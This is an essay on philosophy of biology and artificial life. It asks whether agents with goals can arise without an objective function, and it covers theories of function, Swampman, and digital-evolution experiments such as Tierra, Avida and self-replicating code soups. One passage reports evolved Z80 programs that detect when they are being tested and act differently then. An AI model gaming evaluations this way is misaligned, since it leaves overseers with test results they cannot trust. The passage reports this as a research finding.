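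In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes two kinds of "agential thinking", according to Wilson's review. Some biologists write as if natural selection were an agent that chooses between variants. Others treat the evolved organism as the agent and its traits as means to an end, as when they describe spines as a cactus's strategy for surviving among plant-eating animals. Okasha considers such language well justified for organisms but often misleading for selection. In his chapter *Wright’s Adaptive Landscape, Fisher’s Fundamental Theorem*, he points out that selection climbs hills in the adaptive landscape only under particular conditions, and even then not usually by the steepest route.

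When an organism is treated as an agent in this sense, its "goal" is shorthand for the evolutionary function of its behaviour, roughly the benefit that made the behaviour spread. The organism need not have goals of the kind a fox has. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist might explain that they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha says that the bees do not actually want this.

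The shorthand works only if an organism has what Okasha calls *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. Some genes break this condition by spreading in ways that reduce the organism's fitness. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy all the sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer working sperm, all of which carry the X. Suppose an ordinary male has 100 offspring, 50 of which inherit his X chromosome, while an affected male has only 70, all of which inherit it. The affected male has 30 fewer offspring, but his X chromosome is passed on 20 more times. Most of the fly's traits help it reproduce, but a biologist who assumed that they all did would struggle to explain this one. Similarly, in some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria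 make the plant male-sterile, which helps those genes spread.

Okasha thinks such conflicts are usually limited, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them, including fair division of chromosomes between sperm or eggs. Wilson objects that unity of purpose is a less decisive condition than Okasha makes it sound. People have conflicting aims too, and we still regard them as agents, so unity is probably a matter of degree. That seems right, but it doesn't show that selection works for the organism's benefit, because the sperm-killing chromosome spreads by selection just as good eyesight does.

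### The case for inclusive fitness

Alan Grafen and Andy Gardner defend a stronger version of the idea that organisms are agents. They argue that selection leads organisms to behave as if they were maximising *inclusive fitness*. Gardner defines this as an individual's own reproductive success, minus the effects of other individuals' behaviour on it, plus the effects of the individual's behaviour on the reproductive success of others, weighted by how closely related they are. If a bird gives up one chick of its own so that its full sister can raise three more, its inclusive fitness changes by −1 + ½ × 3 = +0.5. The bird's personal fitness falls, but the helping behaviour can still spread because the sister often carries the same genes. Where relatives don't interact, personal fitness is enough to describe what organisms appear to maximise.

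Grafen supports this by mathematically linking gene frequencies to the best available behaviour. If every individual is already doing the best it can, no heritable difference gives an advantage, and no available alternative would if it appeared. If some individuals do better than others, the genes associated with doing better become more common.

Birch examines the assumptions behind these results. There must be no mutation, and parents must pass on their genes fairly, which excludes the fly's sperm-killing chromosome. All individuals must face the same options and circumstances. Fitness must not depend on how common each type is, which excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gardner and a co-author have proposed getting round this last restriction by counting the current mix of types as part of the environment, but then the best behaviour can change with every generation.

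Birch argues that even within these assumptions, the results don't show that populations reach the best behaviour or stay there. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause anaemia. If everyone had one copy, everyone would have the best available trait. But with random mating, only half of the next generation would have one copy, while a quarter would have two and a quarter would have none and no protection. Grafen has also drawn attention to such cases, and accepts that they raise doubts about what the links mean.

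Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, a reply to Okasha's book, answers that the case for treating organisms as agents never depended on perfect adaptation. In his view, Fisher's theorem identifies the organism as the agent and fitness as its goal, which lets biologists derive and test predictions. The Prisoner's Dilemma supports him up to a point, because we correctly predict that defectors spread if we assume that individuals act in their own interest, but not if we assume that they act for the good of the species. This is a good reason to use the language of agency in research, but it doesn't show that organisms represent inclusive fitness as a goal, which Gardner's argument doesn't require.

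### Is fitness a hidden objective?

One could still call individual fitness the objective of evolution, because fitter types tend to become more common, and anyone who knows the payoffs can predict the next generation. But this describes only the direction of each step, and no quantity need increase over many steps.

A process can still have an objective when its landscape changes. A program that learns chess by playing against itself faces opponents that change as it does, yet its training uses an explicit reward at the end of each game. Evolution uses no such reward, so in the strict sense it did produce agents without an objective function. Their agency does not seem to need a further source either. *Biological agency*, a critique of recent work on the subject, rejects the claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency.

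Evolution is weaker evidence that other processes without an objective could produce general agency. Birch points out that where organisms have traits close to the best available, one possible explanation is that the special conditions under which selection maximises fitness held, at least roughly, while those traits evolved. Capable, goal-seeking animals may therefore have evolved mostly when selection behaved very much like an optimiser. A process with no objective and nothing resembling those conditions might produce endless change, as in rock-paper-scissors, without ever producing capable, goal-seeking agents.

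## Does a history of selection give a thing goals, or only functions?

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Biologists call pumping its function and the noise a side effect, even though doctors find the noise useful. Many philosophers explain the difference by natural selection, since pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce and the noise did not. If they are right, a process with no foresight can give things a purpose of some kind. It is less clear whether such a purpose amounts to a goal, and whether something could have goals without a history of selection.

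### What a heart is for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an analysis of function that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s. On this analysis, the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X being there, and X is there because it does Z. For the heart, pumping meets both conditions, but thumping meets only the first, since thumping is not the reason hearts are there.

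Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with insisting on the difference between a function and a lucky benefit, and illustrates it with fruit flies. Many invertebrates develop faster in the heat and end up smaller. Flies probably need to be larger in dry places to avoid losing moisture. Where one Middle Eastern population lives, the cool places are also dry, so the flies grow large where it helps them. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the same temperature response makes flies smaller where they probably need to be larger. Godfrey-Smith argues that adjusting size to humidity isn't the function of this response even in the Middle Eastern population. The flies would have it anyway, because it results from how their metabolism works.

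Wright's two-line analysis counts too many effects as functions. In Christopher Boorse's best-known counterexample, from 1976, a hose leaks poisonous gas, which knocks out the scientist who would have repaired the hose. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so by Wright's analysis, releasing gas is its function. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small rock in a fast stream props up a larger one. The current would wash the small rock away without the larger one on top, so by the same analysis, the small rock's function would be to prop up the larger one. Wright later accepted a similar objection and added that the effect must be a "virtue", which for natural selection means it must be adaptive.

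Other philosophers made selection or copying part of the definition. In Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), a thing has a function, roughly, if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function and exists partly because they did. The leak and the rock aren't copies of anything, so they don't meet this condition. Karen Neander's 1991 definition applies only to the parts of organisms. A part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused selection to favour the genes for that part.

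According to the *selected-effects* theory, a trait's function is the effect it was selected for. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped blood better left more offspring, which inherited the genes for building such hearts. An animal born today therefore has a heart because earlier hearts pumped blood, and pumping is the heart's function. Those hearts also thumped, but thumping isn't a function because it didn't affect how many offspring the animals left.

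The theory's main attraction is that it explains malfunction. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that pumped. Millikan argues that accounts based on what a thing can do at present have trouble explaining such cases. But a trait's function can change over time. Flying is no longer the function of a penguin's flippers, though they descend from wings that selection shaped for flight. Godfrey-Smith therefore counts as functions only the effects for which selection has recently maintained a trait.

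### New functions within a lifetime

The requirement that traits be copied is a problem for anything an animal learns. The brain keeps some *synapses*, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, and eliminates others, but synapses don't reproduce. Justin Garson's generalised theory drops the copying requirement for this reason. On this theory, a trait's function is the effect that helped it either to reproduce more than its rivals or to persist when they did not (Garson and Papineau 2019, *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*).

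Their example is a rat in a new place with edible red things and inedible blue things. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third that triggers feeding. The rat tries a red thing and gets food, then tries a blue thing and gets nothing. As a result, its brain keeps the synapse from the red neuron and eliminates the one from the blue neuron. The surviving synapse now has the function of causing feeding, even if none of the rat's ancestors saw such objects.

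Real brains may work somewhat like this. A widely accepted hypothesis is that certain neurons release dopamine when a reward is better than expected. Garson and Papineau think it plausible that the dopamine then strengthens the synapses involved in earning the reward, although they say researchers understand this step less well. Such learning uses something like a score, but no designer chose the score or decided what the synapses would be for. It is a separate question whether gradient descent, which adjusts parameters without making them compete, also confers functions.

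Critics reply that persistence is too weak a criterion for function. Justine Kingsbury gives the example of a beach where hard rocks erode more slowly than soft ones. The hard rocks persist because they are hard, but surely hardness isn't their function. Garson and Papineau answer that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances. Synapses do this when they compete for the same target, but the erosion of one rock has no effect on the next. They also answer that selection in the standard biological examples is cumulative, with each improvement building on earlier ones, whereas erosion sorts the rocks only once.

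Stones on a real beach grind against one another, and the hard ones wear down the soft, which weakens the first answer. If that counts as competition, the second answer has to exclude the stones. Garson and Papineau are reluctant to rely on the second answer because it might also exclude clear cases of function. In nineteenth-century Manchester, dark peppered moths spread as soot blackened their surroundings. Many biologists would say their dark wings have the function of camouflage, although this selection may have involved no series of improvements. The generalised theory therefore still needs a more exact account of which interactions count as competition.

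It may also be unnecessary. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Millikan's original theory already allows for new functions. Suppose a chameleon's skin has a mechanism whose function is to match whatever the animal is sitting on. If it sits on a shade of yellow that none of its ancestors encountered, its new colour has the *derived* function of hiding it against that yellow. Similarly, a mechanism selected for forming concepts of whatever a person encounters could produce a concept of democracy, with the function of storing information about democracies.

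Both theories require some selection to come first. Roloff points out that the first occurrence of a trait has no function unless a mechanism that already had a function produced it. But both allow a creature to acquire functions during its life that nobody planned and that its ancestors never had.

### Why a function is not a goal

The heart has a function, but it isn't an agent, because it doesn't look for another way to move blood when an artery is blocked. Okasha agrees with the biologist Ernst Mayr that many things with functions aren't the sort of thing that can have goals. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Only activities, processes and whole organisms can have goals. When a behaviour has a goal, we can usually attribute it to the animal as well. If the goal of migration is to reach a warmer place, for example, then that is also the swallow's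 goal.

Behaviour shaped by selection may lack a goal. Mayr thought that a process was goal-directed if an evolved program guided it to an endpoint. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed in this sense but doesn't seem to be directed at a goal. The leg kicks when a doctor taps the tendon, whatever the kick achieves.

When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, they are often the same. A bird's courtship dance has the function of attracting mates, and it would be natural to call that its goal. Wright argued in 1973 that the two can also differ, using the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. He claimed that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can check with artificial lights. He thought the function of this movement was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with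 sunlight.

Okasha corrects the biology by pointing out that the plankton respond mainly to light, but moving probably benefits them by helping them avoid predators. Wright's point still holds, because the animals follow one thing and benefit from another that usually goes with it. If someone put a lamp over a tank with no predators, the plankton would presumably still respond to the light. This experiment could show what they follow, but we would need evidence about their ancestors' survival to know what the movement is for.

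Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of a goal, but Okasha is less convinced. Suppose a bird searches for food, finds it and therefore survives the night. Finding food and surviving both contributed to the bird's fitness, so a biologist could call either one the function of searching, and the choice is partly a matter of convention. A goal and a function are most clearly separate when the goal and the benefit merely occur together, as with the plankton.

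Even the plankton may not have a goal, if having one requires the ability to reach an outcome in several different ways. A rule such as "swim down when it gets brighter" might predict everything they do, just as a simple rule predicts a thermostat. Selection would then have given them a useful behaviour but not that ability, so a history of selection is not enough to show that something has goals.

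### A duplicate with no history

The opposite question is whether something could have goals without a history of selection. The best-known test case is Donald Davidson's *Swampman* (1987), in which lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules form an exact physical copy of Davidson. In *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, Richmond (2025) imagines asking the copy whether it would rather keep prowling swamps or try for a career in philosophy. The copy would consider the job market and give a thoughtful answer.

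Millikan accepts that on her theory such a duplicate has no functions at all. Its heart isn't for pumping blood, and when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no function either. She and others also use selected functions to explain what mental states are about, a view called *teleosemantics*. A rat's brain state might represent food, for instance, because the behaviour it causes can perform its function only when food is present. On this view Swampman's states represent nothing. If having a goal requires representing it, Swampman doesn't have the goal of leaving the swamp, even if he behaves exactly like someone trying to get out.

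Many people find this absurd. Millikan replies that Swampman is like fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. Having the usual signs of purpose is different from having a purpose, just as turning litmus paper red is different from being an acid. She adds that nothing remotely as complex and well organised for survival has ever existed without the right kind of history, although she doesn't rest her whole case on that.

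The comparison with gold is imperfect, because a chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by testing it, but no test of Swampman's body or behaviour could distinguish him from Davidson. Richmond describes a later argument of Millikan's that gives a better reason for caring about history. Scientists group things into kinds so that what they learn from some members will hold for others, and this works only if the members are alike for a reason. Humans resemble one another because they share ancestors, but Swampman resembles them by accident. He is therefore not a member of *Homo sapiens*, and for the same reason he is not an example of a system that represents things.

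Richmond agrees that we can't just assume Swampman has a mind and draw conclusions from him, but thinks the thought experiment can be used differently. Suppose a student believes that quantum mechanics depends on conscious observers. A teacher could ask the student to imagine a physics laboratory in a universe without consciousness. The usual explanations of its experiments would work exactly as well, so they must not depend on consciousness. Brain scientists reason similarly when they disable part of an animal's brain to see whether the animal can still do a task. With Swampman, we take cognitive science's explanations of how Davidson deliberates, remove his evolutionary history, and ask whether the explanations still work.

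This approach seems more useful for goals. If someone blocked Swampman's path out of the swamp, he would look for another, and if he came to believe that the road lay to the north, he would turn north. Those facts would be evidence of a goal in any other creature, and none of them concerns his ancestors, so Swampman plausibly has goals even though he has no selected functions. History matters more for functions. An ordinary heart has a selected function, though it has no goals. If Swampman's heart starts to fail, there is no selected function for it to fail at, because he has no ancestors.

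### Grounding goals in how a system works now

Some philosophers avoid the problem by basing both functions and goals on a system's present organisation. The simplest version is Robert Cummins's, which defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. This definition is useful in physiology, and Godfrey-Smith thinks biology needs both Cummins's concept and Wright's. But it doesn't give anything a purpose. As Millikan points out, clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle but aren't *for* anything.

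*Self-maintenance* accounts add a requirement that the clouds don't meet. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start from the fact that a living thing must keep using energy to rebuild itself, or it will fall apart. The heart needs the lungs and liver to work, and they need the heart to pump at a suitable rate. On their account, this mutual dependence makes pumping the heart's function, whatever happened to earlier hearts, so Swampman's heart would have the same function as Davidson's from its first beat.

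Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea from bodies to behaviour. A habit guides behaviour, and each repetition strengthens the habit. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but an animal has many habits and skills that support or disrupt one another and have to hold together as a whole. On this view, a goal is a temporary pattern that organises these skills so that different movements lead towards the same end. Behaviour counts as goal-directed only if it starts in a way that relates it to the goal, adjusts when something interferes, and ends appropriately, either by recognising success and moving on or by persisting or giving up sensibly.

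This explains error without appealing to evolutionary history. Barandiaran and Rama apply it to a mistake that Jean Piaget observed in infants. After finding a toy several times in one place, an infant watches someone hide it in a second place but still reaches for the first. On their account, the infant really is pursuing a goal, but its skills and goals no longer match.

A version based only on bodily survival would be hard to reconcile with goals that do the body no good. A salmon that swims upstream to spawn and die is not maintaining its body, and neither is a person on hunger strike. Including the web of habits helps, because a person can preserve a way of life while harming their body. But the more broadly self-maintenance is defined, the harder it is to say what would count against the idea.

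In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue for *field theory*, which holds that a thing is goal-directed when a larger structure around it, which they call a field, guides it. A dung beetle rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal it, and it returns to its course after going round stones and bushes. The beetle needs a working brain to do this, but it can get its heading only from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

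Goal-directedness may always come from outside the thing being guided, but Babcock and McShea argue that an organism can still direct itself because fields can also exist inside it. A current that drags a swimmer out to sea guides the swimmer from outside. When a swimmer heads out to escape noisy children, the guidance comes mainly from the wish for quiet, a large pattern of brain activity that directs the smaller systems controlling the muscles. A system is an agent to the extent that its guidance is internal, and more layers of internal control generally mean more agency.

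This theory is very permissive. It implies that a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed, because gravity guides it to the bottom, and that a hurricane is slightly agential, because its rotating winds direct the eye within it. It also has an odd result for bacteria. *E. coli* swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and makes longer runs when food is becoming more concentrated, which carries it towards the food. According to Babcock and McShea, the bacterium has more agency when it has no such trail to follow, although it then swims about aimlessly and eventually starves. They embrace this result, and argue that organisms do best when they give up some of their agency to the environment. But their "agency" then measures independence from outside guidance, which a system can have a lot of without being good at pursuing goals.

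### Agents and robot lawnmowers

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* raises a difficulty for any theory that defines an agent as something that produces goal-directed behaviour. Suppose an animal's behaviour *B* depends on everything it senses, Γ, according to some rule *f*:

*B* = *f*(Γ).

If natural selection produced the rule an animal follows, selection seems to explain the animal's behaviour, and the animal no more causes that behaviour than a robot lawnmower causes its own. Flexible behaviour doesn't change this, because "measure the distance to the goal, then move to reduce it" is also a rule that selection or an engineer could supply. Goal-directedness would be one more selected function, and calling the animal an agent would add nothing to the explanation.

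In the paper's alternative view, agency begins where inherited rules don't determine what an organism does. The organism deliberates when it has several goals that don't settle the matter, weighs them, and commits itself to one course. A female choosing between mates with different merits may be in this position, because natural selection has given her reasons to prefer each of them without determining which one she chooses.

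The argument shows that we can't quickly infer agency from selection, because an animal whose behaviour was selected for reaching some end may still be only a collection of well-adapted reflexes. But it doesn't follow that an animal with an evolved rule isn't an agent. Selection explains why foxes have brains that can find a way round a hedge, while the working of one fox's brain explains how it got round this hedge today. Babcock and McShea borrow from Dennett a distinction between determining an outcome and controlling it. Someone who throws dice determines how they land but can't control it. Similarly, an animal's genes and surroundings can determine everything it does while the animal itself controls where it goes.

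Selection can favour a mechanism that works across many situations, including new ones, as the example of the chameleon on an unfamiliar yellow suggests. This counts against the paper's further claim that selection cannot have shaped a good response to a situation that never arose before. The paper also cites a mathematical result that, for some decisions made with incomplete information, no algorithm can always find the best behaviour. It concludes that no set of commands could fully determine what an organism does. That doesn't follow, because an organism can use a simple rule that falls short of the best. Deliberation may be an important part of general agency, which involves many goals, but selection may still be able to shape it.

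### Agency with no designer

None of these theories requires a designer. They disagree about whether selection could be missing as well.

| Theory | What it requires | Possible without selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects, with copying | Ancestors that spread because of what they did | Functions are not; goals are not either, if they depend on representation and representation depends on function |
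| Generalised selected effects | Competitors that failed to reproduce or persist as well | The same, but selection within one lifetime is enough |
| Self-maintenance | Parts or habits that keep one another going | Yes |
| Field theory | Internal structures that guide smaller parts | Yes, to a small degree even in a hurricane |
| Deliberation | Weighing goals that don't settle what to do | Yes in principle, though in known organisms selection supplied the goals |

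The absence of an objective function makes no difference to the selected-effects theories, because selection can confer functions without scoring anything. The other three allow more kinds of origin, but they define what an agent is without explaining how a complicated one could arise. Self-maintenance might arise from chemistry alone, and hurricanes form wherever the sea is warm enough, but neither fact makes a complicated agent such as a fox more likely. Millikan observed that every complicated goal-seeker known when she wrote either had a history of selection or was made by creatures that had one, which is relevant even to those who reject her theory. Researchers can try to find out by experiment whether undirected selection can produce such agents a second time.

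## What has evolved in artificial worlds with no fitness score?

Biologists have only one history of life to study, so they can't easily tell which parts of it would happen again if evolution started afresh. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, gave this as a reason for creating Tierra, an artificial world he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Researchers have since built many worlds without a fitness score. Some have produced programs that copy themselves, and others creatures that find food. General agency would require much more, because a general agent can pursue many goals, including in surroundings unlike those it evolved in. It also matters how much the designer supplied at the start, which varies greatly between worlds.

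### Parasites and logic problems

Tierra is a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a single program he had written by hand. Its 80 instructions find where the program begins and ends, reserve a free block of the same size, copy the program into it and start the copy running. The system gives each program a turn on the processor. When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper begins deleting programs, usually the oldest. Copying introduces about one error for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so some offspring differ from their parents.

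No part of Tierra calculates a score, but Ray's rules favour some programs over others. A program moves closer to deletion when one of its instructions fails. If every program gets equal processor time, short programs also have an advantage because they finish copying themselves sooner. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

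Other programs evolved ways to exploit their neighbours. A program in Tierra can't write over another program's memory, but it can run the instructions stored there. In one case, a mutation made the marker at the start of the copying routine identical to the marker at the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring were parasites that could reproduce only by running the copying routine of a nearby program.

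Programs that resisted these parasites then evolved, followed by parasites that got around the resistance. Later came *hyper-parasites*. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine captured the parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite instead. After the hyper-parasites had wiped out the parasites, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, followed by cheats that exploited the groups.

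Ray designed none of these relationships, so Tierra shows that selection without a score can produce adaptations that nobody planned, but not that the programs have goals. A parasite searches for a matching marker within a few hundred instructions and has no other way to reproduce if it doesn't find one. Its instructions have functions in the selected-effects sense, but an observer can predict what it does without mentioning a goal.

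Avida, a later system, also starts with a hand-written program that copies itself, but it rewards programs for solving problems. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues filled a grid with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but couldn't do any logic. A program could speed up its own processing, and therefore its reproduction, by performing any of nine logical operations on strings of binary digits. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU required comparing two strings of 32 digits and marking every position where they matched.

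EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though these populations produced more variants. The simpler operations had provided parts that programs could reuse. In one closely studied population, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler operations.

Avida's table of rewards is a task objective, because people chose the nine operations and how much to reward each one. These choices affected what evolved. Of the 23 mutations that completed EQU, 20 would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded. Avida is therefore evidence about evolution with a score, and it suggests that a score works much better when it also rewards intermediate steps.

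### Where the first self-copier comes from

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that can already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues investigated whether such a program could arise from random code. They began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a row of 64 random bytes. Only ten of a byte's 256 possible values were instructions in the very simple programming language they used. These instructions moved two markers along the row, added or subtracted 1 from a byte, copied a byte from one marker's position to the other's, and repeated a passage of code.

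In each round, or *epoch*, the computer pairs the programs at random and joins each pair into a row of 128 bytes. It runs each row as one program until the program ends or reaches a time limit, then splits the row and returns both halves to the soup. Because instructions and data share the row, a program can rewrite itself and its partner while it runs. The computer also changes a few bytes at random, but it never adds, removes or scores a program.

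If a program happens to contain a loop that copies its own bytes into the other half of the row, its partner becomes a copy of it. Both can then copy themselves over new partners. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. Self-copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then investigated where the self-copiers came from. Takeovers were about as common when they switched off random mutation, so mutation wasn't necessary. Luck in the starting soup didn't seem to explain the result either. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 epochs, compared with 22% when the researchers added one hand-written self-copier at the start. They concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

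How often self-copiers took over depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte program to copy itself, they took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the researchers never saw a takeover, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. When they put a self-copier into these soups, it often took over, so the difficulty was in producing the first one.

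In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues, members of the same Google team, published a reanalysis that changes the explanation. In *BFF*, they developed a way to test directly whether a program copies itself, without waiting for a takeover. They compared the interacting soup with several ways of generating programs at random.

| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
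|---|---|
| Random bytes, with every value equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs running in pairs and rewriting each other | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes the two markers more likely to start exactly one program's length apart, as an exact copy requires. With this mixture, interaction needed about 53 times as many programs as random sampling did. Knierim and colleagues report a 25-fold advantage for random sampling, but they compare the number of programs sampled with the number of interactions, and each interaction produces two programs to test.

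The researchers conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful search method. But the comparison depends on what the searcher knows. The fastest methods require someone to know which bytes are instructions, while the soup beat random sampling without this knowledge by about six to one. The gap was wider when the researchers changed programs gradually, as the soup does. When they altered one byte in a hundred at each step, they had to test 440 million programs on average if every value was equally likely, but only about a million with the best mixture of values.

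Self-copiers still need interaction to spread, because a program can't multiply in a system that treats every program separately. Knierim and colleagues also tested whether self-copiers had to be built from pieces that had already been copied and combined. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Self-copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but could no longer take over.

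In a suitable language, a short self-copier can arise by chance, and natural selection can start without a designer writing the first organism. The ability to copy spreads, and different self-copiers may then compete for space, as they did on a two-dimensional grid in the Forth experiments, but none of this requires a program to do anything except copy itself.

### Bringing the score back

Another group, also mostly from Google, tried to make copying and problem-solving evolve in the same programs (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*). They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, an old microprocessor. They divided the programs among 32 niches and gave each niche a different polynomial to calculate. The Z80 has no instruction for multiplication, which makes the task harder.

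In each epoch, the computer tested every program on three inputs. A program that failed had a 30% chance of interacting with a partner. One that gave three right answers had a chance of up to 100%, reduced if its calculation took many steps. As in the earlier soup, the computer joined the two programs, ran them together and split them apart again. The system itself never copied a program, so a correct solution could spread only if the program containing it could also copy itself.

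Both abilities evolved over a million epochs. The first successful self-copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later ones used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left room for calculation. These compact self-copiers took over even when there were no tasks, because they withstood mutations better, though tasks sped this up.

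A minority of programs also evolved to behave differently in tests and interactions. During a test, one storage location held the input, which was usually not zero, but during an interaction it always held zero. These programs checked the location and stopped early only if it wasn't zero. This saved them time in the test without preventing them from copying themselves later. This behaviour is conditional, but a one-line rule describes it completely.

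The test reintroduces a task objective, since the researchers chose the polynomials and a program's answers affected its chances of reproducing. The score affects reproduction less directly than in Avida, where solving a problem makes a program copy itself faster. The score alone was not enough to get the harder problems solved. When Cicala and colleagues gave each task its own isolated population, 32 times the size of a niche, these populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. The niches did much better when 5% of partners came from anywhere in the world, because solutions to easy tasks could then spread into niches with harder ones.

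The researchers also ran a version in which the system copied programs automatically. It solved more of the harder tasks, since programs could use all their bytes for calculation. But when the copying mechanism also had to evolve, programs reached solutions by more varied routes.

Nils Barricelli had added a similar score in some of the earliest experiments on artificial evolution, which *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) partly repeats. In 1953 Barricelli began with numbers that copied themselves along a row of 512 cells according to simple rules. Parasites emerged, as did groups of numbers that reproduced together and groups that repaired themselves after damage. He later wanted the groups to do more than reproduce, so he made those competing for the same place play a game called TacTix, and the winner reproduced.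 Their play improved over the generations. In both cases the self-copying arose without a score, but the researchers added one to get the programs to solve problems.

### Taking the score away

*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) reports the reverse experiment, in which a population starts with a score and then loses it. A companion paper, *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026), describes the set-up. There are 512 agents on a grid, where two chemicals react and spread. Each agent senses the chemicals around it and its own energy level, then moves, secretes a chemical or does nothing. At first, a score favoured agents that gathered energy quickly. The program reduced the score's weight to zero over 2,000 generations, and each run lasted 10,000.

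Evolution remained active in 7 of 12 runs, counting a run as active if at least a tenth of genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the true share that stay active could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Sharma measured the complexity of the agents' behaviour by how far a record of it could be compressed, and this complexity stopped growing in all seven active runs.

Sharma suspected that complexity would grow again if agents could change their surroundings, and tested this by letting them release a long-lasting chemical. In ten control runs, agents spent the energy to release the chemical, but none appeared. After 50,000 generations, complexity had not grown with or without the chemical, and the agents' actions were equally simple in both cases. The chemical was present in the real runs, but the agents hadn't evolved any use for it.

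The sham runs rule out the energy cost as an explanation for the negative result. The positive result is harder to interpret because Genesis still contains several designed regulators. One tightens or loosens the survival rules to keep between 70% and 90% of the population viable. Another stores a varied collection of genomes, cuts back lineages that become too common, and returns stored genomes to the population when novelty falls too low. When Sharma removed either regulator, more than 90% of runs failed.

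Sharma argues that these mechanisms control viability and diversity without rewarding performance. But the second measures novelty and acts on the measurement, much as novelty search does. The program also chooses survivors by comparing agents' energy efficiency, resource gathering and stability of interactions, which is close to optimising all three. *Genesis* is a short workshop paper, and its 7 successful runs show only that evolution can continue when these mechanisms replace a single score. The companion paper reports that networks in a later version grew from about 52 to 467 nodes and that their behaviour became more varied, but the tests used a single random seed.

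### Moving patterns in Lenia

Lifelike movement can appear even in a world where nothing reproduces. Lenia is a *cellular automaton*, a grid in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates each cell based on the cells around it. Its cells change smoothly through a range of values, unlike those in the Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, which are either on or off. With certain rules and starting arrangements, a blob forms and glides across the grid while keeping its shape. Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, identified more than 400 "species" of such patterns.

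The update rule contains no score, but researchers often used one to find the patterns. Chan discovered many by *interactive evolutionary computation*, in which a person helps choose which candidates the computer breeds from. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) describes automated searches for as many different patterns as possible. *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia* (2023) notes that a search can also aim at a particular ability, such as movement.

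Such searches are useful because random rules rarely produce a pattern that stays in one piece, and even more rarely one that also moves. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) found that moving patterns discovered by hand often died when they hit an obstacle, so it used an automatic search for rules and starting arrangements that produce moving patterns able to survive such disturbances. Such a pattern contains no objective, but researchers found it because a search with an objective selected it.

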